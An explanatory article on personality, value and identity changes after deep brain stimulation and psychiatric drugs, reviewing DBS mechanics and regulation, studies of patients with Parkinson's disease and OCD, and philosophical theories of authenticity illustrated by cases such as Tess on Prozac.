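# Personality and value change from deep brain stimulation and psychiatric treatment

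## What are these treatments, and what could they change in a person?

Some treatments for disorders of the brain and mind change what a patient wants, values or believes. The change can be a side effect, as when an operation for Parkinson's disease steadies a man's hands but leaves him reckless with money. It can also be the purpose of the treatment, as when doctors prescribe drugs to weaken a craving for alcohol or a delusion. In either case, patients may come to disagree with views they held before treatment, sometimes about the treatment itself.

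Much of the debate over such changes developed around deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen brain region and doctors adjust the current from outside the body. In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Pugh traces the debate to three interview studies from the early 2000s. The patients interviewed had received DBS for Parkinson's disease, a progressive movement disorder, and some said they no longer felt like themselves.

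### How deep brain stimulation works

A surgeon passes thin wires, called leads, through the skull until the electrodes at their tips reach the target. The leads run under the skin to a pulse generator below the collarbone or in the abdomen, which constantly sends out tiny electrical pulses, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Activa® Parkinson's Control System* (2002).

Clinicians shape the pulses with an external programmer. They set the amplitude (the strength of each pulse), the frequency (how many pulses a second) and the pulse width (how long each one lasts), and they choose which electrodes are active. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for Medtronic's current system gives a formula for the energy that reaches the brain when the device holds the current constant:

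energy = current² × frequency × pulse width × impedance

Impedance is the opposition to the flow of current. Doubling the frequency doubles the energy, while doubling the current quadruples it. Patients can adjust the stimulation with a simpler programmer of their own, within limits the clinician sets.

Researchers do not fully understand why the pulses help. The older theory is that stimulation silences a malfunctioning region, much as a surgical lesion would. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) review the psychological and ethical literature in *Deep Brain Stimulation* and describe newer theories that stimulation disrupts abnormal rhythms and lets whole circuits communicate more normally. Unlike a lesion, stimulation can be turned down or off, though some of its effects may persist afterward.

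The brain areas targeted help explain why a treatment for movement can affect personality. In Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually target the subthalamic nucleus or the internal part of the globus pallidus, two clusters of cells deep in the brain. The subthalamic nucleus is small, and current meant for its motor part can spread to parts with other functions. Sremic and colleagues report that hypomania, a milder form of mania with elevated mood and reduced restraint, arises most often from stimulation towards the front and underside of this nucleus, and that clinicians can usually manage it by changing the stimulation settings. The FDA summary lists apathy, aggression, euphoria, disinhibition, depression and suicide among the potential adverse effects, but how often they occur is disputed.

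### Regulatory standing in late 2026

DBS is an established therapy for Parkinson's disease. The FDA approved Medtronic's system for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease more broadly in January 2002, as an addition to medication. Medtronic now has competitors, including Boston Scientific, which won approval for its own system in December 2017, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017). More than 100,000 people with the disease have received an implant, according to BioWorld's *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows* (2026).

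The newest development is adaptive stimulation, in which the device measures electrical rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles a second around the electrode and continually adjusts the strength of stimulation in response, within limits set by the clinician. Patients can pause this mode, which returns the device to a fixed level of stimulation. Medtronic (2025) announced European and British certification in January 2025, and FDA approval followed in February. The supporting trial enrolled 85 patients, all of whom knew when their device was in adaptive mode. Its threshold for success was made stricter after the fact, which ruled out a formal statistical test. The trial also excluded people who scored above 25 on a standard depression questionnaire, so it provides only weak evidence about how adaptive stimulation affects depressed mood.

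DBS is allowed on more limited terms for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive thoughts drive repeated acts such as washing or checking. Since February 2009 the FDA has permitted this use under a humanitarian device exemption, which is meant for rare conditions. The manufacturer must show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but doesn't have to meet the full standard of proof that the device works. HealthDay's *FDA Issues Exemption for Device That Treats OCD* reported that such exemptions were limited at the time to conditions affecting fewer than 4,000 Americans a year. The evidence for the decision came from 26 patients. According to Medtronic, the exemption covers adults with chronic, severe OCD in whom at least three antidepressants of the most common class have failed. The electrodes go into the anterior limb of the internal capsule, a band of fibres between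 the frontal cortex and deeper structures. DBS for OCD was still allowed under the exemption in February 2026, when Technology Networks' *Frontal Brain Activity Linked to Compulsive Behavior in OCD* reported that about 60 per cent of patients benefit.

DBS for depression remains experimental. The FDA has given Abbott's system a Breakthrough Device designation (Abbott, 2024), which speeds up the agency's work with a manufacturer but is not an approval. Abbott is now running the TRANSCEND trial, which is planned to include 100 adults who have had an inadequate response to at least four antidepressant treatments (CenterWatch, *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*). All of them receive electrodes in the white matter of the subcallosal cingulate, a region involved in mood. For twelve months, half receive stimulation and half do not, under double-blind conditions.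 After that, everyone receives it. The trial is due to finish in April 2029.

A controlled trial of this kind matters because earlier results conflict. Sremic and colleagues cite promising studies and others that found no reduction in symptoms. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that a Chinese team claimed in November that all six of its patients responded. The team had no control group and had published no paper. Its company hopes to start registration trials in 2027.

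### What the other treatments aim at

Antidepressants are the most familiar of these treatments. The most common class, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), slows the reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Doctors prescribe SSRIs to relieve low mood and anxiety, and some patients find they also become bolder or emotionally flatter.

Anti-craving drugs target a desire. Naltrexone blocks the receptors that produce the pleasure of opioids and some of the pleasure of alcohol. Methadone and buprenorphine act on the same receptors slowly and steadily, which holds off withdrawal and the urge to use.

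Antipsychotics affect beliefs and perceptions. Most weaken signalling by dopamine, another chemical messenger, and psychiatrists use them to reduce delusions and hallucinations. They also lessen the elation and drive of mania.

In psychedelic-assisted therapy, a patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms", once or a few times under supervision, with psychotherapy before and after. The intense experience is meant to loosen fixed habits of thought and feeling, for example in depression or addiction. Some patients come away with new convictions about themselves or the nature of reality.

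### What "personality change" can mean

Psychologists have no agreed definition of personality. Sremic and colleagues fall back on the one in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis: a persistent pattern of inner experience and behaviour. That is broad enough to cover almost anything a treatment might do to someone, and the ethical literature has often been broader still. Pugh complains that writers lump personality, identity, autonomy, authenticity, agency and self together, sometimes under a single acronym, and so talk past one another. At least seven kinds of change need separate names:

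- A *trait* is a lasting disposition, such as caution or sociability.
- A *mood* is a state of feeling that colours everything else for a time, such as gloom or elation.
- A *preference* is a liking for one thing over another.
- A *value* is something a person holds to be important, and by which she judges her own preferences.
- A *belief* is something she takes to be true.
- Her *sense of self* is her own impression of who she is, and of whether she is still that person.
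- Her *numerical identity* is her being one and the same individual over time, as opposed to being similar in character.

Joan, an invented patient, is a retired bookkeeper of sixty-four with Parkinson's disease. She is careful and rather low-spirited, and she saves for her grandchildren. After DBS her tremor eases and her mood lifts. She becomes talkative and impulsive, gives up crosswords for dancing, and books a cruise without looking at the price. Yet she still thinks her grandchildren's future matters more than her own pleasure, and she is uncomfortable when she sees her bank statement. Her beliefs are as sound as before, and she knows that she has Parkinson's disease and that the device treats only its symptoms. She feels like the woman she was at thirty, but her husband says he hardly recognises her.

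Joan's mood, traits and preferences have changed, but her values and beliefs have not, and she says her sense of self has been restored. She might instead have stayed as quiet and careful as ever but stopped caring what happened to her grandchildren. A temperament questionnaire would probably detect the changes Joan had but miss this one, although many people would find it more disturbing.

Numerical identity differs from the other kinds of identity because almost nothing that happens in a clinic threatens it. Patients do talk of "becoming a different person", but if that were literally true, the person who consented to the operation would no longer exist and could not benefit from it. Pugh thinks it highly unlikely that DBS could do this. On the biological view, Joan persists as long as the same living human animal does. On the psychological view of the philosopher Derek Parfit, she persists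 through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires, and a chain breaks only if fewer than half of the connections that ordinarily hold from one day to the next survive. Alzheimer's disease might eventually break the chain, but a new taste for cruises would not. Pugh suggests that talk of a different person usually concerns narrative identity, the self as formed by the life story through which someone makes sense of her traits, acts and experiences.

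### Decision-making capacity

Suppose the neurologist offers to lower the amplitude, which might bring back Joan's caution but also some of her tremor, and she refuses. Legally, whether her refusal stands depends on her decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and to communicate a choice. Capacity is judged separately for each decision.

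The Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales gives the test in a form that is easy to state. Everyone starts with a presumption of capacity, and anyone who wants to displace it must show on the balance of probabilities that the person lacks capacity for this decision at this time. That takes two findings. The person must be unable to do at least one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way;
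- retain it, if only for a short period;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

The person must also be unable to decide because of an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the UK Supreme Court told assessors to ask first whether the person is unable to decide, and only then whether such an impairment or disturbance is the cause. A diagnosis or an implanted electrode therefore doesn't prove incapacity by itself. Assessors must also have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision.

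Joan can explain that the lower setting would help her savings but make her hands worse, and she can say why she would rather keep dancing. She very likely passes the capacity test. The test doesn't settle whether the liking for risk behind her choice is her own or a product of the stimulation. An assessor could try to consider that under "use or weigh", but the four abilities concern how someone reaches a decision, and a person can reason clearly from a value that stimulation gave her last month.

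### Authenticity and alienation

The missing idea is authenticity, which desires, values or traits have when they are in some sense a person's own. In some theories, this depends on the person's history, and in others on what she endorses on reflection. The choice between them matters a good deal for Joan.

Alienation is experiencing one's own desires, feelings or acts as foreign. Joan would be alienated from her spending if the urge to book another cruise felt like something happening to her. This feeling may not correspond to a lack of authenticity. A person can feel that a desire caused by a device is entirely her own, or feel estranged from a temper she has had since childhood.

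People also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as wanting not to want a drug. If Joan longs for the cruise but wishes she did not, her two levels of desire conflict. They agree if she is glad to be a woman who longs for cruises, though the stimulation may have contributed to that gladness too.

Her husband's view also has some weight. Sremic and colleagues note that some patients report the return of a self from before their illness, while others become impulsive in ways that carers see more readily than the patients do. We can no longer question Joan as she was before the operation, but she told her surgeon then that she would hate to become careless with money and that he should turn the stimulation down if it happened.

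Is the changed Joan authentic? And when she, her husband and her earlier self disagree about the setting, whose judgment counts?

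## How often does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Joan is invented, and researchers disagree about how many real patients resemble her. The worry began with patients who were distressed even though DBS had improved their movement. Schüpbach and colleagues described such patients in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006) and recorded remarks such as "I feel like a robot" and "I feel like an electric doll".

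That year, several of the same researchers attributed the trouble to the difficulty of fitting back into family and working life, rather than directly to a change of personality. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) quote this view in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*.

For *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people with Parkinson's disease who had received DBS, and 47 per cent reported some form of self-estrangement, a feeling of no longer being oneself. This figure counts people who reported a feeling, which can have more than one source. A woman may feel estranged because she has become reckless, or because she can button her own coat after ten years of needing her husband to do it. Merner and colleagues add that this study, like several other early ones, recorded both welcome and unwelcome changes.

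### The "bubble" dispute

A year later, two members of that team and a third colleague criticised the literature they had helped to build. *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, 2018) reviewed more than 1,535 articles and argued that the idea had become an "unchallenged narrative" in neuroethics, the ethics of brain science. Only eight of the studies that had examined patients first-hand (12.5 per cent) gave significant support to a link between DBS and changes to personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or self (PIAAAS), and none of the eight had a control group. In one of the replies, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) call this the review's most striking finding.

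The dispute matters because someone with severe Parkinson's disease might turn down an effective operation after reading that it would make her a stranger to her family. If philosophers had based that warning on a few quotations, they would be partly responsible for her decision.

The review went further and described the changes as extremely rare, because only some of 168 patients, out of roughly 150,000 people with implants, had reported one. Critics pointed out that nobody had asked the other 149,832. They also calculated that if the 47 per cent from the 2017 interviews held for everyone, about 70,500 people would be affected. Neither figure is a usable estimate, because the low one requires assuming that patients who weren't asked hadn't changed, and the high one requires assuming that a small group of interviewees was typical of all patients with implants.

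The choice of search terms mattered too. A neurologist whose patient becomes manic after surgery will probably write "hypomania" in her report, and a psychologist may write "adjustment problems". Neither is likely to write "authenticity", so a search for philosophers' terms can miss the cases that worry philosophers. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020) accept in their reply to critics, *Deflating the deep brain stimulation causes personality changes bubble*, that their search terms had limits, and say they never meant to provide a systematic review.

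Gilbert and colleagues concede less about the patient's "electric doll" remark. Ethicists had taken it as evidence that stimulation threatens a patient's control over her own actions. Gilbert and colleagues think it more likely that she was describing an altered body image, the oddness of having wires and a battery inside her, which is how the original interviewers understood it. Critics replied that people act through their bodies, so a disturbed body image already disturbs agency. They may be right, but nobody can tell what the patient meant from half a dozen words, and Gilbert and colleagues are right that only the full interview, or another one, could settle it.

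Their account of causation is harder to accept. They say a cause should be either necessary, meaning the change never occurs without it, or sufficient, meaning the change always follows it. If DBS is neither, they call it epiphenomenal, meaning that it only accompanies the change. Smoking would fail this test as a cause of lung cancer, because some smokers never develop the disease and some non-smokers do. A patient deciding about surgery needs to know whether stimulation raises the chance of an unwelcome change, and by how much.

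Still, the two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Gilbert and colleagues recommend staying agnostic until there is better data. Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes look relatively rare, and suspect that ethicists wrote about them so much because they raise interesting philosophical questions.

### What patients and relatives report in Parkinson's disease

Most early studies asked patients after surgery to recall what they had been like before it, but Merner and colleagues began studying patients before surgery. They approached 58 consecutive patients whom the Cleveland Clinic had approved for DBS for Parkinson's disease and recruited 52, each with a care partner, usually a spouse. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. The most common answers concerned positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and sociability.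 The patient and partner then marked on a line how strongly the patient showed each characteristic, and did so again six and twelve months after surgery. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds.

Both patients' and partners' ratings rose on average. The researchers also looked for individual changes by comparing each rating at six months with the one before surgery. They counted a difference of at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread. By that standard, 23 patients rose on at least one characteristic, 4 fell on at least one, and 22 showed no meaningful change. Based on the partners' ratings, 21 rose and 4 fell.

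If these changes were only noise, rises and falls should have been about equally common, but the patients' ratings contained 38 rises and 5 falls. Hope is a more serious rival explanation, since the study had no comparison group, and people who have had brain surgery, or watched a husband go through it, have reason to see an improvement. Merner and colleagues doubt that hope had much influence, because at least six months had passed, but the wish to have chosen well can easily last that long. Their doubt is better supported by the finding that the changes did not track the improvement in movement, which suggests that relief at moving better did not influence the other ratings.

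The method is well suited to detecting the loss of something a patient values, but less suited to detecting something new and unwelcome. If Joan had listed her humour, kindness and independence, her ratings for all three might have risen after the operation while her savings disappeared. The researchers included a rating of the whole self, which should detect some of these changes, but a single mark on a line can't show what has changed.

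Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, report much more negative results from Sweden and Denmark. They studied 17 patients with DBS and 15 who received levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug, through a pump into the intestine. Each patient and one close relative used a standard list of 44 descriptions to say whether each had become more true of the patient since treatment began, less true, or neither. The list covers five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and unstable mood).

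Of the 17 DBS patients, 12 said they had become less extraverted and 11 said they had become less conscientious. Fourteen of their relatives said the patient had become more neurotic. Patients and relatives disagreed most about agreeableness. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the paper's abstract) thought the patient had become less agreeable.

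These proportions are much higher than 4 in 49, but they measure something different. Each answer scored minus one, zero or plus one, and any total above or below zero counted as a change in the trait. A patient who marked one of the eight neuroticism items as increased and the other seven as unchanged would therefore count as having become more neurotic. Participants also relied on memory. The typical DBS patient had started treatment four years earlier, long enough for Parkinson's disease itself to have changed their personality considerably.

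The sample was small and partly self-selected. Of 67 patients invited in the first round, 24 ended up in the analysis with a relative, and the other eight patients analysed came from a later study. The paper also contradicts itself on quality of life. In the results section, 7 of the 17 DBS patients reported a better quality of life, but the discussion refers to a reduced quality of life in 71 per cent of them.

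The pump patients are the most informative group in the study because they had no electrodes in their brains. Even so, 10 of the 15 reported becoming less conscientious, and 11 of their relatives said the patients had become more neurotic, much as the relatives of DBS patients did. If similar changes follow both treatments, electrical stimulation probably doesn't fully explain the changes after DBS. Extraversion is a possible exception, because pump patients tended to see themselves as more adventurous rather than less.

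Relatives may also notice changes that patients miss. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives reported, three months after surgery, that they had become less thoughtful and more likely to act on impulse. The patients did not report this. Merner and colleagues found closer agreement between patients and care partners, though the care partners were rating characteristics that the patients had chosen.

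### Why the cause is hard to find

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease grows irritable and withdrawn in the two years after his operation. Several things could explain the change. His disease has advanced, and Parkinson's itself affects mood and character. His doctors have probably cut his dopamine drugs, which encourage exploration and novelty-seeking, and Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why their DBS patients became less outgoing. The electrode may sit slightly off target and stimulate a neighbouring circuit. Or he may be well enough to return to his job and his marriage after his colleagues and spouse have adjusted to his illness.

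Random assignment controls for the first of these, because the disease should advance equally in both groups. EARLYSTIM, a trial at 17 European surgical centres, randomised 251 relatively young patients with early movement complications to drugs alone or to drugs plus stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, and followed them for two years. According to NEJM Clinician, quality of life was better with DBS, and a secondary analysis examined behaviour, apathy and depression. But the trial was unblinded, and the device's manufacturer funded it. This design also can't separate the effects of stimulation from those of the medication changes that accompany it. Scales for apathy and depression leave out much of what concerns ethicists, such as whether a patient still cares about the same people.

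Changing the stimulation settings can help a doctor judge whether DBS caused a change in a particular patient. Mosley and colleagues, who responded to the bubble paper with data, described ten people with Parkinson's disease who developed behavioural and psychiatric symptoms after DBS. The symptoms lessened when clinicians adjusted the stimulation or moved the lead, and three of the ten had no psychiatric history. This is good evidence that stimulation can produce such changes in some people, but it doesn't show how many, because the researchers chose these patients for having the symptoms. Thomson and colleagues interviewed 16 clinicians, and those who treated movement disorders described personality changes as mostly short-lived, often occurring within the first three months, and usually manageable.

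Pugh and colleagues ask whether stimulation changes a person directly or whether the change comes from getting better. They work out what researchers could establish by comparing a patient with the stimulator on and off.

- If a patient's personality changes under stimulation although his symptoms don't improve, and the change disappears with the device off, stimulation is probably acting directly.
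- If his symptoms improve and his personality stays the same, recovery doesn't have to bring a change with it.
- If his symptoms improve and his personality changes too, and the change disappears with the device off, the comparison settles nothing. Both explanations predict the same result.

Unfortunately, existing reports mostly describe the last pattern. To get round this, researchers would need a control group who started out equally ill and recovered equally well without DBS. Such people are scarce, since doctors often turn to DBS only after other treatments have failed. The Swedish and Danish pump patients are a rough approximation, but they were not randomly assigned to the pump and had been on it for a much shorter time than the others had been on DBS. Gilbert and colleagues add that stimulation may alter the connections between nerve cells over the long term, in which case switching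 it off would not bring back the person who existed before surgery.

Pugh and colleagues doubt that it matters much whether the current changes a patient's personality directly or his recovery does. A patient who has become a stranger to his wife has a problem either way. That seems right for the consent form, which should mention the risk in both cases. It is less convincing for later treatment, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the current is spreading into the wrong tissue, the neurologist should change the settings. But if the couple are struggling with a recovery that neither had prepared for, lowering the current would bring back the tremor and might not resolve their conflict.

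Group averages can obscure rare, severe cases. In Cleveland, the mean rating rose even though four patients had lost something they valued. Small studies also make such cases hard to count. Given ordinary sampling error, 4 patients in 49 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent. If one patient in a hundred underwent a disastrous change, a study of 49 would have about a 60 per cent chance of including no such patient. Critics of the bubble paper similarly noted that randomised trials are usually too small to catch rare harms. Case reports therefore remain worth publishing, even though they can't yield a rate.

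For Parkinson's disease, the evidence is fairly reassuring but limited. In the first year, most patients and their partners report that the characteristics they value are unchanged or stronger, and a minority report a loss. Stimulation itself can cause troubling changes in behaviour, which clinicians can often reduce. Nobody has measured well how often severe changes last or what happens to personality over five or ten years. According to Merner and colleagues, only a handful of earlier studies had used standard tests of behaviour. Most of those relied on small groups of patients who were easy to recruit, and their results conflict.

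### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression

The question is less clear in psychiatric treatment, because someone with OCD agrees to surgery in order to think, feel and behave differently. The clinicians in Thomson's interviews who worked with psychiatric patients did not speak of personality changes. They recorded unwelcome changes as adverse events and welcome ones as the return of the person from before the illness, so their records would be a poor source for estimating how often personality changes.

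The fullest account comes from de Haan and colleagues, who interviewed 18 people receiving DBS for OCD in Amsterdam, between 6 and 91 months after the operation. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt she had become less herself. (Whether they were right is a separate question, which also arises with antidepressants.) The researchers had picked patients with varied experiences, and therapists sometimes recommended people who were good at describing theirs, so the proportions are a poor guide to OCD patients in general.

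Even the wording of the question was a problem. Among people who felt they were at last who they really were, some said they had changed completely as a person, and others said they had not changed at all. A yes-or-no questionnaire would have recorded these as opposite answers.

Most of them described a change in how they acted. They spoke up, accepted invitations, lost their tempers and laughed out loud, but their convictions and outlook on life stayed much the same. In the terms used for Joan, their traits had shifted more than their values. The changes in one woman, whom the researchers call Janet, are harder to classify. DBS greatly reduced her symptoms, but she could no longer concentrate on a magazine, felt less creative, and cared less about helping other people. She lost friends over it. She disliked several of these changes but still thought, on balance, that this was who she was,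 and that OCD had made her adapt too much to others.

Adrian, another participant, had lived with OCD since he was 13. With stimulation, he lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions. Within minutes of the device being switched on, someone in the room told him he had changed completely. He believes he has become the man he would have been without the illness. His wife is glad he suffers less, but says he is not the man she married. She says he talks to strangers in shops and doesn't notice when he is annoying people. When his doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came straight back.

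No one can check Adrian's belief, because he had OCD for his whole adult life before stimulation. The same is true of many of the other participants. Nine participants tried to judge their new behaviour by comparing it with how they had been before the illness began, which for some meant in childhood. Parkinson's disease, by contrast, usually begins late in life, so a spouse can at least remember what the person was like before it.

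Sometimes a change can be traced to the stimulation settings. One woman developed a sexual appetite so strong that she felt as if someone else were standing next to her, and it went away when her therapist changed the stimulation. Most of the changes are harder to attribute. The Amsterdam patients also received cognitive behavioural therapy, many still took medication, and the end of decades of compulsions would change almost anyone's life. The only participant who noticed no change had also benefited least, which led de Haan and colleagues to ask whether DBS can relieve OCD without having any effect on personality.

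There is even less evidence from patients treated for depression, and the effect of expectation is a particular problem. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial in which 3 of 15 patients responded to active stimulation after 16 weeks, compared with 2 of 14 who had electrodes implanted but received no current. Another trial, however, found a difference between real and sham stimulation. Because patients can improve without current, a report of feeling like a new person can't be attributed to the current without a blinded comparison.

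The psychiatric evidence shows what kinds of change occur. Patients with OCD often welcome these changes, though the people close to them sometimes do not. The evidence isn't yet enough to estimate how common unwanted changes are in patients with OCD or depression.

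## Is a person on antidepressants still authentic?

Most of the OCD patients in the Amsterdam interviews felt that DBS had made them more themselves. A patient taking an antidepressant had made a similar claim more than twenty years earlier, and philosophers still argue about whether she could have been right.

### Tess and "cosmetic psychopharmacology"

In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess. She had suffered abuse as a child, and she was depressed and had thoughts of suicide. After other drugs and therapy had failed, Kramer prescribed Prozac (fluoxetine), an SSRI then new to the American market. Her work became more satisfying, her relationships improved, and she was "astonished at the sensation of being free from depression". She stopped the drug after nine months and continued to do well. About eight months later, she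 told Kramer that she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself."

Ahlin Marceta (2020), in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, finds two conflicting intuitions in the case. Tess seems the best judge of whether she was herself on Prozac, yet a drug had produced the state she was judging. The self she missed had also first appeared with the drug, so it was less than a year and a half old, and she preferred it to the one she had lived with before.

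Kramer's phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" refers to using drugs to move someone from one normal state to another that the person prefers or other people reward, as when a shy salesman takes a pill to become outgoing. Like cosmetic surgery, it treats no disease. Tess's first prescription was not cosmetic, because she was seriously ill. A later one would come closer if she was no longer depressed but preferred the person she had been on Prozac. If there is no illness to treat, a doctor needs another reason to prescribe, and an obvious candidate is that the drug makes the patient more herself.

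### A self to discover

Essentialism is the philosophical view that each person has a deep and lasting self, which she finds rather than chooses, and that she is authentic when she lives by it. This view fits the way Tess talked, as if abuse and depression had hidden her real self and Prozac had revealed it.

Ahlin Marceta points out that this explanation assumes that something in Tess stayed the same from before the abuse until Kramer met her. Nobody could check that, because before the abuse she was a child, with no job or adult friendships to compare with the later ones. An essentialist could equally claim that the real Tess was grave and wary, and that the drug hid her.

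A large change in personality can still be authentic. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, whose ghosts can be said to help him discover that he was never a miser at heart. But readers of *A Christmas Carol* already prefer the reformed Scrooge, and that preference may be the main reason they see him as the real one.

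The bioethicist Carl Elliott also thinks of the self as something a person can be true to or lose sight of, but he worries about a different sort of patient. He imagines a suburban accountant who has everything he was supposed to want and finds it empty. Elliott calls this alienation, by which he means being out of step with the life one leads, a broader sense of the word than the one used above. An antidepressant might cheer the accountant up without changing his life. If his unease is a fitting response to that life, the drug has made him less aware of something true. Elliott does not deny that drugs help people with severe depression.

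Tess is a poor example of the danger that a drug will merely reconcile someone to a bad life, because her work and relationships improved. A closer example comes from *‘In my life antidepressants have been…’* (Gibson, Cartwright and Read, 2016), which analysed comments from 1,747 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants. One respondent wrote of staying in an unhealthy relationship because the drugs made unacceptable treatment tolerable.

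### A self to create

The philosopher David DeGrazia doesn't think Tess has to find an original self. People can shape who they are, with or without drugs, and the result is authentic if the project is honest and autonomous. Pugh and colleagues list his three conditions for autonomy:

1. The person chooses the project because she prefers it.
2. She identifies with that preference and prefers to have it, at least when she considers the matter.
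3. Her identification doesn't come mainly from influences that she would find alienating if she reflected carefully.

Tess clearly meets the first condition, and probably the second. The third is harder to judge, because Prozac may have made her prefer the person she was while taking it. She had been off the drug for about eight months when she said she was not herself, so it was no longer directly producing that preference. But her mood was declining at the time, and low mood might make anyone long for an earlier, happier self.

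DeGrazia's second condition follows a tradition going back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s. They held that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it with a second-order desire, so an addict's unwanted craving is not her own. Critics replied that the second-order desire must also be endorsed by a further desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt later answered that the endorsing can stop when someone is wholehearted about a desire.

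According to Pugh and colleagues, Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope find Frankfurt's and DeGrazia's accounts of authenticity unhelpful in practice. Suppose Tess is trying to decide whether to go back on Prozac and asks which of her two selves is authentic. Frankfurt and DeGrazia would tell her that it is whichever one she commits herself to, or endorses after careful reflection. But she wanted to know which self was authentic so that she could decide which one to endorse.

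### Coherence with a person's values

Pugh and colleagues try to keep the idea of endorsement and give it a basis. They say that a person values something when she believes it is good, meaning she thinks she has reason to pursue it. Her true self consists of those values and rational beliefs that cohere, meaning roughly that they are compatible with one another. If two of her desires conflict, she asks which would be more valuable to fulfil given everything else she values and believes, and that desire can become part of her true self.

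Pugh and colleagues also insist that authenticity depends on how a person's values hold together over time. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill disagree, and think one can assess it at a single moment. They give the example of a woman who has had severe OCD for many years. Continuing to have compulsions might fit her life story better, but her real self might be better off without them. Pugh and colleagues answer that at a single moment she can test a present value only against her other present values, which are equally in doubt. Values she has held for years are a firmer guide. In earlier work on DBS for anorexia, they therefore proposed asking patients to reflect on their changed moods and behaviour both with the stimulator on and with it off.

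Tess had a similar, unplanned chance to compare her life before, during and after Prozac. If she had long valued good work and close friendships, and depression had kept her from both, then her new ease with people is authentic. Pugh and colleagues separate the authenticity of a trait from the authenticity of a value, so a new trait can serve a value someone has held for decades. By this standard, Joan's dancing would be authentic, but her spending would not, because she still puts her grandchildren first.

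The account has an awkward consequence for people whose values formed in bad conditions. A woman who learned as a child to expect little and please everyone may have a perfectly coherent set of values built around doing so. If a drug made her assertive, her assertiveness would conflict with nearly everything she had stood for. Pugh and colleagues could say that her belief that she deserves little is irrational, and so no part of her true self. That works in clear cases, but in others someone has to decide which beliefs are rational. (Values that come with an illness raise a harder version of this problem, taken up in a later section.)

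### Are there true selves at all?

Some philosophers argue that Tess most likely has no hidden, essential self to be true to, and that "I'm not myself" means only that she felt better before and wants to feel that way again. Neil Levy, whom Pugh and colleagues follow, takes a middle position. He holds that people have dispositions and talents that suit them to some lives more than others, and that they can change, though only partly and with difficulty, but that neither fact requires a fixed essence.

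Pugh and colleagues cite a psychology review by George Newman and others, which concludes that people tend to see good features, especially morally good ones, as part of the true self, whether they are judging themselves or someone else. They also tend to think of those features as deep, biological and unchanging. One of the New Zealand respondents reasoned this way, writing "I am a considerate and selfless person" and saying that the antidepressants had brought out "the complete opposite".

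The finding makes "that's not really her" poor evidence from a relative or doctor, though it doesn't prove that there are no true selves or that bad traits can't belong to them. Joan's husband thinks thrift is a virtue, so he will tend to see the Joan who saved as the real one. A friend who thought she had always been too cautious might say the real Joan is the one who booked the cruise. Both would sound as if they were reporting a fact about Joan. Pugh and colleagues warn that talk of authenticity can therefore disguise paternalism. It would be better for the husband to say what has changed and why he minds.

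A patient's judgement of herself can be biased in the same way, because most people would rather disown their cruelty than their kindness. But if authenticity depends on a person's values, her own values, unlike her husband's, should influence the judgement of whether she is authentic.

### Do antidepressants change personality, or only mood?

The theories assume that the drug changed Tess's personality. But a depressed person tends to describe her own character gloomily, so when her mood lifts, her answers to a personality questionnaire may improve even if her personality has not changed. Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues (2009) tested this explanation in *Personality change during depression treatment*. They randomly assigned 240 adults with moderate to severe depression to the SSRI paroxetine (120 people), a placebo (60), or cognitive therapy, in which a therapist helps the patient examine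 and change habits of thought (60).

In Tang and colleagues' study, placebo patients' depression scores improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism scores fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion scores rose by only 0.08, and neither personality change was statistically significant. If these personality scores simply reflected mood, they should have changed more. Patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion as placebo patients whose depression had improved equally.

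The ratios are less precise than they sound because dividing by a number close to zero gives an unstable result. The difference between the groups is more reliable, since it remained clear for both traits after Tang and colleagues adjusted for improvement in depression. When they instead adjusted for the change in neuroticism, paroxetine no longer had a significant advantage over placebo in relieving depression. They suggest that the drug may relieve depression partly by changing personality.

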